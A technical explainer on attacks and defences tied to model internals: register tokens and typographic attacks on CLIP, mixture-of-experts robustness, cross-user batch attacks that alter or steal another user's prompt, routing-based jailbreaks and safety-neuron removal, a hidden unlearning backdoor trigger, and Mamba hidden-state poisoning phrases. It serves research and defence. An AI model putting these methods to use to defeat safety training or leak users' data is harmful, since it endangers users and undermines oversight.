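Researchers first noticed the artifact behind the defence because it spoiled vision transformers' attention maps. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported bright spots on these maps in plain areas of background. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, about 2% of tokens were at these spots, and their norm (the length of a token's vector) was roughly ten times that of the others. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

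To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to make predictions from a single token.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| The pixels in its square (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The object's ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| The model of an aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

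A high-norm token therefore holds less information about its own square and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network finds squares that add little information beyond what their neighbours contain, and reuses their tokens as storage.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues gave the network extra tokens, called registers, which start with learned values instead of a piece of the image. The network can store information in them while it runs, and discards them at the end. Networks trained with registers no longer produced the high-norm image tokens. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, though the team generally used four. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, but a method that uses DINOv2's output to locate objects succeeded on 55.4% of images in one dataset, up from 35.3%.

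Not every vision transformer needs registers. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the findings for the largest DINOv2 but found no clear outliers in its small and base versions. However, a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many high-norm tokens as a much larger one, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Bright spots in attention maps also don't always correspond to high-norm tokens.

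The contents of these tokens also depend on the architecture. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks the image in stages, high-norm tokens preserved their position perfectly and were worse than ordinary ones for classification. A defence that relies on such tokens losing their local content may therefore not work on every architecture. OpenCLIP is a better candidate for that defence because, in its base version, the error in reconstructing a square's pixels was 984 for high-norm tokens and 573 for ordinary ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues say the underlying cause of the artifact remains unknown.

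### Moving the artifact onto the text

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to control the artifact without retraining. They ran 1,000 ImageNet images through an OpenCLIP model and recorded the largest token norm after each component. The norm jumped after the small fully connected network in layer 6, and the class token began attending heavily to the outlier tokens immediately afterwards.

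They then compared how active the neurons in that network were on outlier tokens and on ordinary ones. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the outliers. These "register neurons" responded to all the outliers in an image, wherever they appeared.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark every token whose norm exceeds a threshold, which was 75 for OpenCLIP.
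2. Average each neuron's activity over the marked tokens, searching only the layers up to the point where outliers appear.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues kept ten.
4. When processing a new image, copy each of these neurons' highest activity to the chosen tokens and set its activity to zero everywhere else.

Suppose a register neuron's activity on four tokens is 0, 9, 1 and 0, and the written word covers the fourth. The edit changes these values to 0, 0, 0 and 9. Later layers then produce a high-norm token over the word instead of over the background. Making the same change to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

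The outliers can also go into an extra blank token outside the image, which then works much like a trained register. Moving them there left OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet essentially unchanged, while setting the neurons to zero without moving their activity lowered it by about 20%, so the network needs the large values somewhere. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, report a related result for chat models that accept images. Attention sinks are tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever the question. When they sent the attention that image sinks received back to a sink in the text, the models' answers did not change.

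To block typographic attacks on OpenAI's original CLIP, Jiang and colleagues used optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads text in images, to locate the largest region of text. They then moved the outliers onto the tokens covering that region. On the roughly 1,000 images of RTA-100, this reduced the attack success rate from 50.5% to 7.5% while changing only about 0.02% of the model's neurons. The paper's introduction describes this as a 43% improvement in robustness, but the rate fell by 43 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 85%.

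Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing the text region, about 10% of the image, with its average colour before the image entered the model. This reduced attack success to 7.6%, which differs from the register-neuron result by about one image in 1,000. The protection therefore depends on finding the text, and register neurons are just one way to hide it once it is found. The register-neuron experiment is stronger evidence that outlier tokens lose their local content. If the information about the word had moved to other tokens, the attack would probably have kept working.

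An attacker who knew about the defence might evade the text detector by using unusual lettering. Because the method covers only the largest region, the attacker could also write a large harmless word beside a smaller misleading one. Jiang and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks like these. They also seem to have compared each image with only two labels, the true one and the written one, so the 7.5% does not mean that CLIP would identify 92.5% of the objects when choosing from 100 classes.

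### Switching off the heads that read

Another kind of defence leaves the text in place and stops the model from using it. To find attention heads that attend to text, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention from the class token to the image went to that region.

Dyslexify tries switching off attention heads one at a time, starting with those that attend most to text. It skips a head if switching it off does not improve accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point or more, or after too many skips in a row. Switching off a head removes what it adds to the class token but leaves its effect on other tokens.

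The resulting sets of heads were small, from 8 of 144 in the smallest OpenCLIP model to 26 of 576 in the largest. Accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 12 to 17 points, to between 62.0% and 72.9%. On the melanoma dataset, accuracy under attack recovered from 62.1% to 81.4%. But the edited models' accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points, so the method suits tasks where text in the image is irrelevant.

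When an image contained no writing, the class token in the most text-focused of these heads directed more of its attention to itself. Hufe and colleagues found that forcing the heads to do this weakened the attack, while forcing them to attend more to the image strengthened it. The attention sink protects the model here because attention that stays on the class token can't bring in the written word.

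Liu and colleagues use the same switch but choose the heads differently. They pick random directions in a head's output and ask which image tokens push the output that way. If a token has attention weight a and value v along the chosen direction, and the head's output in that direction is o, a small rise in the token's score changes the output at the rate

a(v − o)

In the earlier example with the cat's ear, fur and wall, the ear had a weight of 0.422 and a value of 2, and the output was 1.27. The ear's influence is therefore 0.422 × (2 − 1.27), or about 0.31. Liu and colleagues average the positive influences separately over tokens with text and tokens without, then select the heads where text dominates. This takes under a minute and uses 1,280 images with added text, whereas Dyslexify has to test the model repeatedly on labelled images.

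The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models. All three attack sets use handwritten notes. Defense-Prefix, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), inserts a learned token before each class name without changing CLIP's weights.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary ImageNet-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.2% |
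| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% |

Liu and colleagues' method has the best averages but is not the best for every model. With the second-smallest model, it scored 68.9% on RTA-100, while Dyslexify scored 71.0%. The Disentangling and PAINT sets contain only 180 and 110 images, so small differences in scores on them mean little.

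Hufe and colleagues found that blurring the text in an image was more effective than switching off heads with Dyslexify. They added printed words to ImageNet-100 images, then used OCR to find the words and blurred them. For the second-largest model, accuracy under attack rose from 46.7% to 79.6% with blurring and to 68.8% with Dyslexify. Blurring was more effective at all five model sizes and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. However, the text detector has to run on every image, while Dyslexify edits the model once. The added words were in standard fonts, which are probably easier to detect than writing designed to avoid detection.

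Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on Dyslexify, arguing that one is infeasible because an attacker cannot compute a gradient for a choice of written words. But an attacker can search without gradients, as Square Attack does, by trying different words, handwriting, sizes and positions and keeping whatever works. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could design images that draw more attention from the attention heads that process text. The reported gains therefore apply to attackers who do not know about the defence.

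The benefit has also been small in chat models. Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads in the image encoders of seven recent models and asked them questions about pictures containing misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. Chat models usually take in all the image tokens instead of a single class token, so the written word can affect the answer through many more routes. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this limitation.

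### Attacks that exploit outliers and sinks

If moving outliers onto a word can hide the word, moving them onto an object might hide the object. Jiang and colleagues did not try this as an attack, but ordinary attacks seem to affect these outliers too. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, compared the largest values inside three vision transformers on an image before and after an attack. The attack made these values much smaller in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 and somewhat larger in DeiT-III. The comparison used a single image per model and does not show that the change caused the errors.

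Registers gave no useful protection in the same study. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, DINOv2 classified at most 0.3% of ImageNet images correctly without registers and at most 0.9% with them. Pulfer and colleagues then trained ten additional tokens to keep the model's output stable under attack, which raised accuracy on the attacked images to between 30.5% and 69.9%. The attacker knew the model's weights but not the tokens, so this was not a white-box attack on the defended system. Training the tokens took about 200 steps, and Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train similar ones to build a better attack.

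Attackers can also create their own sinks. Attention-Fool used an adversarial patch to make one token attract attention from nearly all the others. Some newer object detectors resist this because each token attends to only a few chosen positions. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) instead makes small changes across the whole image, with a budget of 8/255. The attack disrupts the model's attention wherever the model has detected an object. It cut the average precision of the detector DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 out of 100, about a quarter of the score left by the best earlier attack. On a detector whose tokens attend to only a few positions, it cut the score from 56.8 to 1.44.

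Jayasundara and colleagues tried four ways to corrupt DETR's attention, and each left the model with a score below 3. One of them spread attention evenly over the image, which is close to what PatchGuard encourages as a defence. PatchGuard trains its network to work that way, but DETR depends on attending to particular places. A detector can therefore fail even when no single token dominates its attention.

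Sinks also occur in the text that chat models write. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that image descriptions tend to drift away from the picture after a sink token, which is often a punctuation mark or an article. They altered images to encourage such sinks, which increased the number of sentences containing invented details by up to 10.9%. The altered images also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, commercial models from 2024 whose internals the attackers could not see.

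In language models, the first few tokens of the input often act as attention sinks. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forgetting to Forget* that this makes them a good place for a hidden trigger. They trained models to appear to have forgotten certain material but to recall it when a particular phrase was present. The trigger worked better at the start of the input than in the middle or at the end. The attacker has to control part of the model's training, which isn't necessary for an attack that sticks a note on an object.

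## Expert routing: smoother functions and leaks between users

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but runs only a few of them on each input. With suitable training, it can be about as hard to fool as an ordinary network that uses more than three times as much computation. But it also has a risk that ordinary networks don't. When a service processes several users' requests together, the requests may compete for the same sub-networks, so one user's request can change another's answer or even reveal what the other wrote.

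### How a router divides the work

In a transformer, a mixture-of-experts layer usually takes the place of the small fully connected network that follows attention. The layer holds n such networks, called experts, and a router, which is often just one layer of weights. The router scores every expert for each token. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · eᵢ(x)

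Here eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert that did not run.

Suppose a router gives four experts weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the top two run. Many designs rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.75 and 0.25. If the two experts output 4 and 8, the layer outputs 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

Expert routing saves computation by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. Mixtral-8×7B, an open language model with eight experts per layer, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*). *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-OSS, Llama 4, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 among the language models that now use the mixture-of-experts design.

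### The slope of a routed function

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem shows that extra parameters make a smoother function possible, but a router can make the function jump. In the example above, an attacker might change the input until the second and third experts tie at 0.175 each. If the third expert would output −8, the layer outputs 4.9 on one side of the tie and 1.3 on the other, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

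Puigcerver and colleagues therefore analysed a smooth version in which every expert runs and a softmax sets the weights. Expert i has a list of router weights sᵢ, and its share of the output, pᵢ, depends on how well sᵢ matches the input. They proved that the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer is at most

maxᵢ Lᵢ + maxₓ ‖Σᵢ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) (sᵢ − s̄(x))‖

where Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, fᵢ(x) is its output and s̄ is the average of the router's lists, weighted by the shares. The steepest expert determines the first term. The second comes from the router, since a change in the input also changes the shares.

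With two experts, the router's term simplifies to

p(1 − p) · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

where p is the first expert's share. It is largest, for given outputs, when the experts have equal shares, because p(1 − p) is then one quarter. Suppose the experts' outputs differ by 4 and the router's lists differ by 2. At equal shares the term is ¼ × 4 × 2 = 2. If the first expert has 99% of the weight, the term is only 0.08, because a small change to the input barely alters the shares. It is also small at equal shares if the experts nearly agree. With outputs that differ by 0.2, it is 0.1. Routing is therefore dangerous where the router is undecided and the experts disagree.

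The first term can be much smaller than the slope of an ordinary network. Puigcerver and colleagues showed this for linear experts with fixed routing, where each expert fits its own share of the data by least squares. For example, suppose one group of inputs varies only along a first axis, with labels equal to 3 times the position, and another varies only along a second axis, with labels equal to 4 times the position. Two experts can fit the groups with slopes of 3 and 4, while a single linear model that fits both groups has a slope of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

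If there are E groups and all the experts are equally steep, the single model is √E times steeper than any of them. With sixteen experts, each could have a quarter of the single model's slope. This best case requires the groups to lie in subspaces at right angles to one another and the router to send each group to its own expert. The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap, and it can reverse. If the second group is a mirror image of the first with the same labels, both experts have to be steeper than the best single linear model, which has a slope of zero. That model is flat only because it fits neither group and outputs zero for every input.

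The proof also assumes that routing is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker's attempts to send an input to a different expert by changing it.

### Tests on ImageNet

Puigcerver and colleagues then compared a vision transformer with a version in which every second fully connected network was replaced by a layer of 32 experts, two of which ran for each token. They trained both models on 300 million images and adapted them to ImageNet. The expert model misclassified 17.8% of unaltered images and the ordinary one 19.3%. Under 40 steps of PGD, the expert model still misclassified fewer images over a wide range of attack budgets, both before and after adversarial training. A 100-step attack that adjusts its own step size gave the same ranking.

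The expert model used more computation than the ordinary model, at 12.4 billion operations per image compared with 8.9 billion. A larger ordinary transformer roughly matched the expert model's accuracy, both with and without an attack, but took 17.9 billion. The expert model therefore used about 30% less computation than the larger transformer for similar robustness. Part of its lead over the smaller transformer under attack was already present without an attack.

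The attacks often changed which experts ran. In the earliest expert layer, plain PGD changed up to about a fifth of the choices and the stronger attack about half, yet accuracy held up better than in the ordinary model. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts give similar outputs for inputs near the router's boundaries, which is the condition that keeps the router's term small. They also tried attacking the router's load balancing to overload some experts, but this gave the attacker no significant advantage.

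On the dataset of 300 million images, adding experts improved robustness up to 16 experts. On ImageNet, every model with more than two experts was about equally robust. Experts that agree with each other make routing safe, but they are also partly redundant.

### Adversarial training with experts

Adversarial training was harder for convolutional networks with experts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, built experts from subsets of each layer's filters. Their main tests used two experts per layer, each with half the filters. They compared this design with the full network and with a small network the size of a single path through the experts. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

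| Network and training | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, adversarial training | 50.1% | 44.7% | 0.54 |
| Small network, adversarial training | 48.1% | 42.2% | 0.14 |
| Experts, adversarial training | 45.6% | 40.4% | 0.15 |
| Experts, alternating adversarial training | 51.8% | 45.1% | 0.15 |

With the usual method, the expert network did worse than the small one despite having more parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can succeed by targeting either the router or the experts it selects. When they hardened only the router, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 37.6%. An attack left the choice of experts unchanged for 76% of images, but the network still misclassified more than half of those. Hardening the experts afterwards improved overall accuracy but made the router's choices less stable again.

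In their solution, each round adjusts the routers against attacks while the experts stay fixed, then adjusts the experts while the routers stay fixed. The resulting expert network scored 1.7 points higher than the full network under PGD but only 0.4 points higher under AutoAttack, so the clearer benefit is that it needs 72% less computation. But with a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the expert network scored lower than the full one under PGD, at 40.0% compared with 44.5%.

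In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced whole blocks or single layers of ResNets with experts and tested them on CIFAR-100. Experts improved robustness in adversarially trained networks but made little difference otherwise. One expert layer near the end of the network worked better than two.

They also found that the router could make the model less robust. Experts that receive many inputs early in training improve faster, so the router picks them more often, and a few may end up processing nearly all the inputs. Developers add a balancing term to the loss to prevent this. One common version of that term didn't work here, and the overused experts also received most of the adversarial training. In three of five networks, some of these experts, used alone for every image, withstood PGD better than the complete model. The best scored up to 7.5 points higher than an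 ordinary ResNet-18. The router was evidently not sending attacked images to the experts best able to handle them.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use experts to resist several kinds of change at once. A network hardened against ℓ∞ changes may be easy to fool with ℓ1 changes, for which the budget limits the total change over all pixels. They train one network against each kind, then find a curve of intermediate weights that joins the two:

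weights(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

The weights of the two trained networks are θ₁ and θ₂, and t runs from 0 to 1. Further training adjusts only ω, bending the curve so that the networks along it are robust too. Networks at different points on the curve resist different attacks, so Zhang and Wang pick several as experts. To save parameters, they give only the most influential layers separate experts and share the rest.

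This improved on the best earlier method's accuracy against the combination of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that specialisation is dangerous because an attacker who can steer an image to the expert weakest against the current attack may defeat the whole model. They therefore reject any expert that does too badly against the kind of attack it handles worst, even if it is excellent against another.

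### High scores from weak attacks

Some papers report much larger gains for expert models, but routing can make a standard attack unreliable. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an undefended model with four ResNet-18 experts on CIFAR-10. The model classified 52.5% of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack on the whole model. A second attack targeted only the experts by holding the router's weights fixed while computing the gradient, and the complete model's accuracy on the resulting images was 3.1%.

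Both attacks had the same budget, so the full attack could have made the same damaging changes but did not find them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts are more fragile than the router. The gap also looks like gradient masking, since removing the router from the gradient made the attack far more effective. AutoAttack on the whole model left 14.3% accuracy, which still overestimated the model's robustness.

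Their proposed defence has the same problem. During adversarial training, it adds a penalty if an attack changes the output of the router's second-choice expert, because an attack may make the router switch to that expert. It then combines the hardened model with an ordinary one and trains the pair together. The pair classified 92.3% of ordinary images correctly, and 74.6% of images under PGD attack. The 74.6% is close to the best score on RobustBench, but RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which reduced the pair's accuracy to 54.6%. When AutoAttack targeted only the ordinary half of the pair, accuracy fell to 45.6%.

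Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, combine nine ResNet-18 networks and run all of them on every image, losing the usual saving in computation. They report 64.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD with three restarts. This attack was probably too weak to measure robustness well, because an undefended ResNet-18 kept 37% accuracy under it and seven other ordinary networks kept 38% to 46%. Chen and colleagues' undefended expert model scored 0% under PGD at the same budget.

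Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that gradient masking does not explain their results, because accuracy falls steadily as the attack budget grows and their model contains no randomness. These observations rule out some forms of masking but not all. Their own tests also show that a weak attack can mislead, since Chen and colleagues' method scored 42.7% on photographs of house numbers under 50-step PGD but 8.1% with 100 steps and restarts. An AutoAttack result for the nine-network model would be more informative.

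### When an expert runs out of room

In the attacks so far, the attacker changes the input that the model gets wrong, but routing can also let an attacker affect the model's result for another user's input. Services group requests into batches to use their hardware fully. In an ordinary transformer, the requests in a batch pass through the same weights without affecting each other's results.

Experts can break this separation because a batch may send too many tokens to one of them. To avoid wasted memory and idle hardware, some systems limit how many tokens each expert will accept. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula:

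capacity = k · C · B · T / n, rounded to a whole number

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each, k is the number of experts per token and n is the number of experts. The slack C allows for uneven demand. At C = 1, the experts have just enough room if each receives the same number of tokens.

Suppose a batch contains one two-token request from each of two users, and the model has two experts, with one expert per token and no slack. Each expert then has room for 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. If all four tokens score highest for the first expert, a common routing method that works through the batch in order fills that expert with the first user's two tokens. Depending on the system, the second user's tokens then go to another expert or skip the layer and continue unchanged along its shortcut. If the first user had sent something else, the second user's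 tokens might have reached the first expert, and the model might have given the second user a different answer.

Hayes and colleagues turned this into an attack in what they call a toy setting. They gave Mixtral a capacity limit and put eight prompts of 12 tokens in a batch. Seven belonged to the attacker, and the victim's prompt, always last, asked for the answer to 1 + 1. At first, the model gave "2" a probability of 26% and "1" about 20%, making them its two most likely answers. The attacker changed words in the other seven prompts at random and kept any change that made "2" less likely relative to "1". After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and displaced one of the victim's tokens, and the model's most likely answer had become "1".

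The example was easy to upset because the two answers had similar probabilities before the attack. The attacker also needed to control the order of the batch and see the model's output scores for the victim's prompt. The attack failed when the victim's prompt came first instead of last. Hayes and colleagues tried the same seven prompts on two other sums and caused an error on one, which is very little evidence that an attacker could prepare a batch in advance and use it against unknown requests.

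The attack's success depended most on expert capacity. In the main test, each expert had room for 38 of the 96 tokens, or 40% of the batch. The attack also worked at 20%, but it failed at 50% and at every larger capacity Hayes and colleagues tried. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, and they confirmed that the attack does not work on this default version.

Removing the limit, or setting it to the size of the whole batch, stops this attack completely but can waste computation. Hayes and colleagues tested three measures that use less computation: shuffling the order of requests, raising the limit, and choosing experts at random in proportion to their weights instead of always taking the highest. Their attack failed against each, but they warn that none guarantees protection. They used a simple random search, and one guided by gradients might do better. For sensitive requests, they suggest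 running the model twice with different batch orders and investigating if the answers differ substantially.

### Recovering another user's words

If one user's tokens can displace another's, the displacement also carries information. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that an attacker could use it to read a victim's prompt. They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch, taking those that score highest for it. This gives every expert the same load, but whether an expert takes one user's token depends on what the other users sent.

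This creates a side channel, meaning that the system leaks information through how it works instead of through its intended output. An attacker who shares a batch with a victim can submit guesses about the victim's text. A correct guess ties with the victim's token, and how the software breaks the tie detectably affects the output the attacker receives. By repeating this, the attacker recovers the text one token at a time.

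Yona and colleagues used the 1,000 most common English words as secret messages and recovered 996 of them in full, along with 4,833 of the 4,838 total characters. The attack needed up to about 100 queries to the target model per character on average. An attacker who already had a guess for the whole message could check it with two queries.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The model consisted of only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed to use expert-choice routing.
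- The attacker knew that each character was one of 27, the lowercase letters and the space.
- The researchers rounded the router's weights to five digits so that exact ties would occur.
- The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the position of every request in the batch, and could have the victim's message processed again and again alongside new guesses.

The work on the attacker's own copy of the model also grows exponentially with depth. For each guess, the general method may have to consider every combination of experts that could have processed a token. Two layers of eight experts give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems. They expect later versions to need fewer queries and perhaps no copy of the model, and they suspect that other routing methods leak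 too.

They mainly recommend preventing different users' data in a batch from affecting one another. Randomness in the capacity, the batch order, the inputs or the routing would also disrupt an attack that needs such precise control.

Neither experiment attacked Mixtral as its developers released it. A commercial service's exposure depends on how it limits capacity and groups users' requests, not just on whether the model has experts. The channel between users here is an accidental result of saving computation, but a dishonest supplier could also create one deliberately.

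### Safety behaviour that depends on the route

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In an expert model, some experts may contribute more to refusals than others, so whether the model refuses can depend on which experts run. Meng and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this. An attacker can write prompts that shift the routing, fine-tune the model on harmful examples, or disable the parts most involved in refusing. The last two require the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work that found disabling 1% to 5% of a model's neurons was enough to make its safety training collapse.

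Some defences protect the router, and others repair the experts that matter most for safety. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) does both, training the router to make similar choices for adversarial and ordinary inputs. The paper also tests an adaptive attack, which searches for text that makes the model comply while steering it away from the repaired experts. On an open model called OLMoE, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with no defence, 60% after the usual safety retraining of all the weights, and 12% with the paper's defence. These results support dealing with routing directly, but the defence was tested by its own designers, and independent attackers would provide better evidence of whether it can be broken.

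Meng and colleagues propose making safety less dependent on routing. Many recent models have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. The layer's output is then

output = Σ (shared experts) + Σ (experts chosen by the router)

DeepSeek's models, Llama 4, Kimi-K2 and one version of Google's Gemma 4 include shared experts. Meng and colleagues searched four open models for neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. These neurons were less common in the shared experts, at 63% to 89% of their density in the routed ones, but the shared experts process every token.

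Their method, SEAL, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains additions to the shared experts, using pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. The additions amount to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after SEAL. Jailbreak prompts are requests written to get past a model's safety training.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | After malicious fine-tuning |
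|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

Average scores on five tests of general ability fell by less than one point. A variant that protects the existing safety neurons during training gave broadly similar results, but improved Qwen3.5 more after malicious fine-tuning, to 33.8%. When Meng and colleagues combined their method with a router defence, the attack success rate fell to as low as 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone.

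The improvement is large for plain requests but much smaller for jailbreak prompts. With SEAL itself, fine-tuning still defeats the protection about half the time or more. Shared experts remain active when an attacker changes the route, but an attacker with the weights can retrain them too.

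## Language models built differently from the standard transformer

Expert routing changes the small networks that follow attention, but some language models replace attention itself. State space models such as Mamba, which appeared in 2023, condense the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. A short phrase planted in the text can overwrite part of that memory, which cannot happen in a transformer. The damage measured in Mamba so far is modest, and models that combine Mamba with attention mostly resist the simplest form of the attack.

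### A memory of fixed size

A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, whose length never changes. Its work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, which makes it attractive for long documents. The update is

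hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where hₜ is the hidden state after token t and xₜ represents the token itself. Aₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and Bₜ sets how much of the new token to add.

In Mamba, the current token affects how much of the old memory each layer keeps and how much of the token it adds. The layer computes a positive step size Δₜ from the token, then multiplies each number in the memory by exp(Δₜa), where a is a negative constant learned in training. If a is −1, a step of 0.02 keeps 98% of the old value and a step of 0.69 keeps 50%. A larger step also adds more of the new token. Mamba can therefore leave its memory almost unchanged when it reads filler, and replace more of it when it reads something important.

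An attacker can exploit this by choosing tokens that produce large steps. If each token keeps half of the old memory, only 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, remains after six tokens. If each token kept 98%, the same loss would take about 206 tokens. Suppose a number in the memory starts at 10, and each of the six tokens halves it and then adds 1. The number ends at 2.13, of which only 0.16 comes from the earlier text. A transformer that reads the same six tokens still has the keys and values of everything before them, so it can use the original text to answer a later question.

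Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, give a condition for the new input to outweigh the old memory. If every token in the phrase shrinks the memory by at least a factor ρ, and the last one adds an amount of size m, it is enough that the phrase has more than

log(‖h‖/m) / −log ρ

tokens, where ‖h‖ is the size of the memory beforehand. With a memory of size 10, m = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 3.3, so four tokens are enough. With ρ = 0.98 it gives 114. The proof does not show that short phrases with a low ρ exist in a trained model. In normal operation every token shrinks the memory a little, so a long enough stretch of harmless text would meet the condition too.

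Le Mercier and colleagues searched for short phrases by building them one token at a time, trying 1,000 random tokens at each step. They compared the first layer's memory after a text plus the phrase with its memory after the phrase alone. For the best six-token phrase, the two memories had a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means identical directions. At least in that layer, a few tokens can replace nearly everything stored from the earlier text.

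### How much Mamba loses

To measure the effect on answers, Le Mercier and colleagues built a retrieval test from the abstracts of 120 recent machine-learning papers. The model reads one abstract, then a short trigger phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally answers two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The seven main triggers are plain English phrases that an attacker can write without access to the model's weights, and they imitate things such as a system notice or the end of an earlier conversation.

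The test converts accuracy to a score on which guessing gets 0 and perfect accuracy gets 1:

score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same data. SmolLM3-3B is a stronger transformer of similar size. Jamba-1.7-Mini combines Mamba and attention layers and has 52 billion parameters.

| Model | Type | Score without a trigger | Average score with a trigger |
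|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State space | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, but its accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 54.5%, because it was not much better than guessing to begin with. Across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven triggers caused statistically significant losses of 5.0 to 8.1 points. The other two caused losses of less than 2 points each, which could be due to chance.

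Pythia is the closest match to Mamba but a poor control. It answered only about 52% of the questions correctly without a trigger, so a trigger could barely lower its score. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore added SmolLM3, and no trigger lowered its score below 0.983. But SmolLM3, unlike Mamba-2.8b, has been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open, instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size, so they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism instead of on this comparison.

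The link between the mechanism and the wrong answers is also incomplete. A stronger search for triggers that overwrite the first layer's memory produced mostly triggers that did less damage than the plain English ones, so overwriting that layer is not enough to make the model fail. The wording of the triggers suggests another possible cause. A fake answer saying that the model had deleted the earlier text lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points, but a matching one saying that it had kept the text still lowered it by 5.4, so Mamba was evidently not just following an instruction to forget. It may have lost the text from memory, or the fake answer may have made the text look like part of a finished conversation. The second explanation could also apply to an untuned transformer, but Pythia's score was too low to test it.

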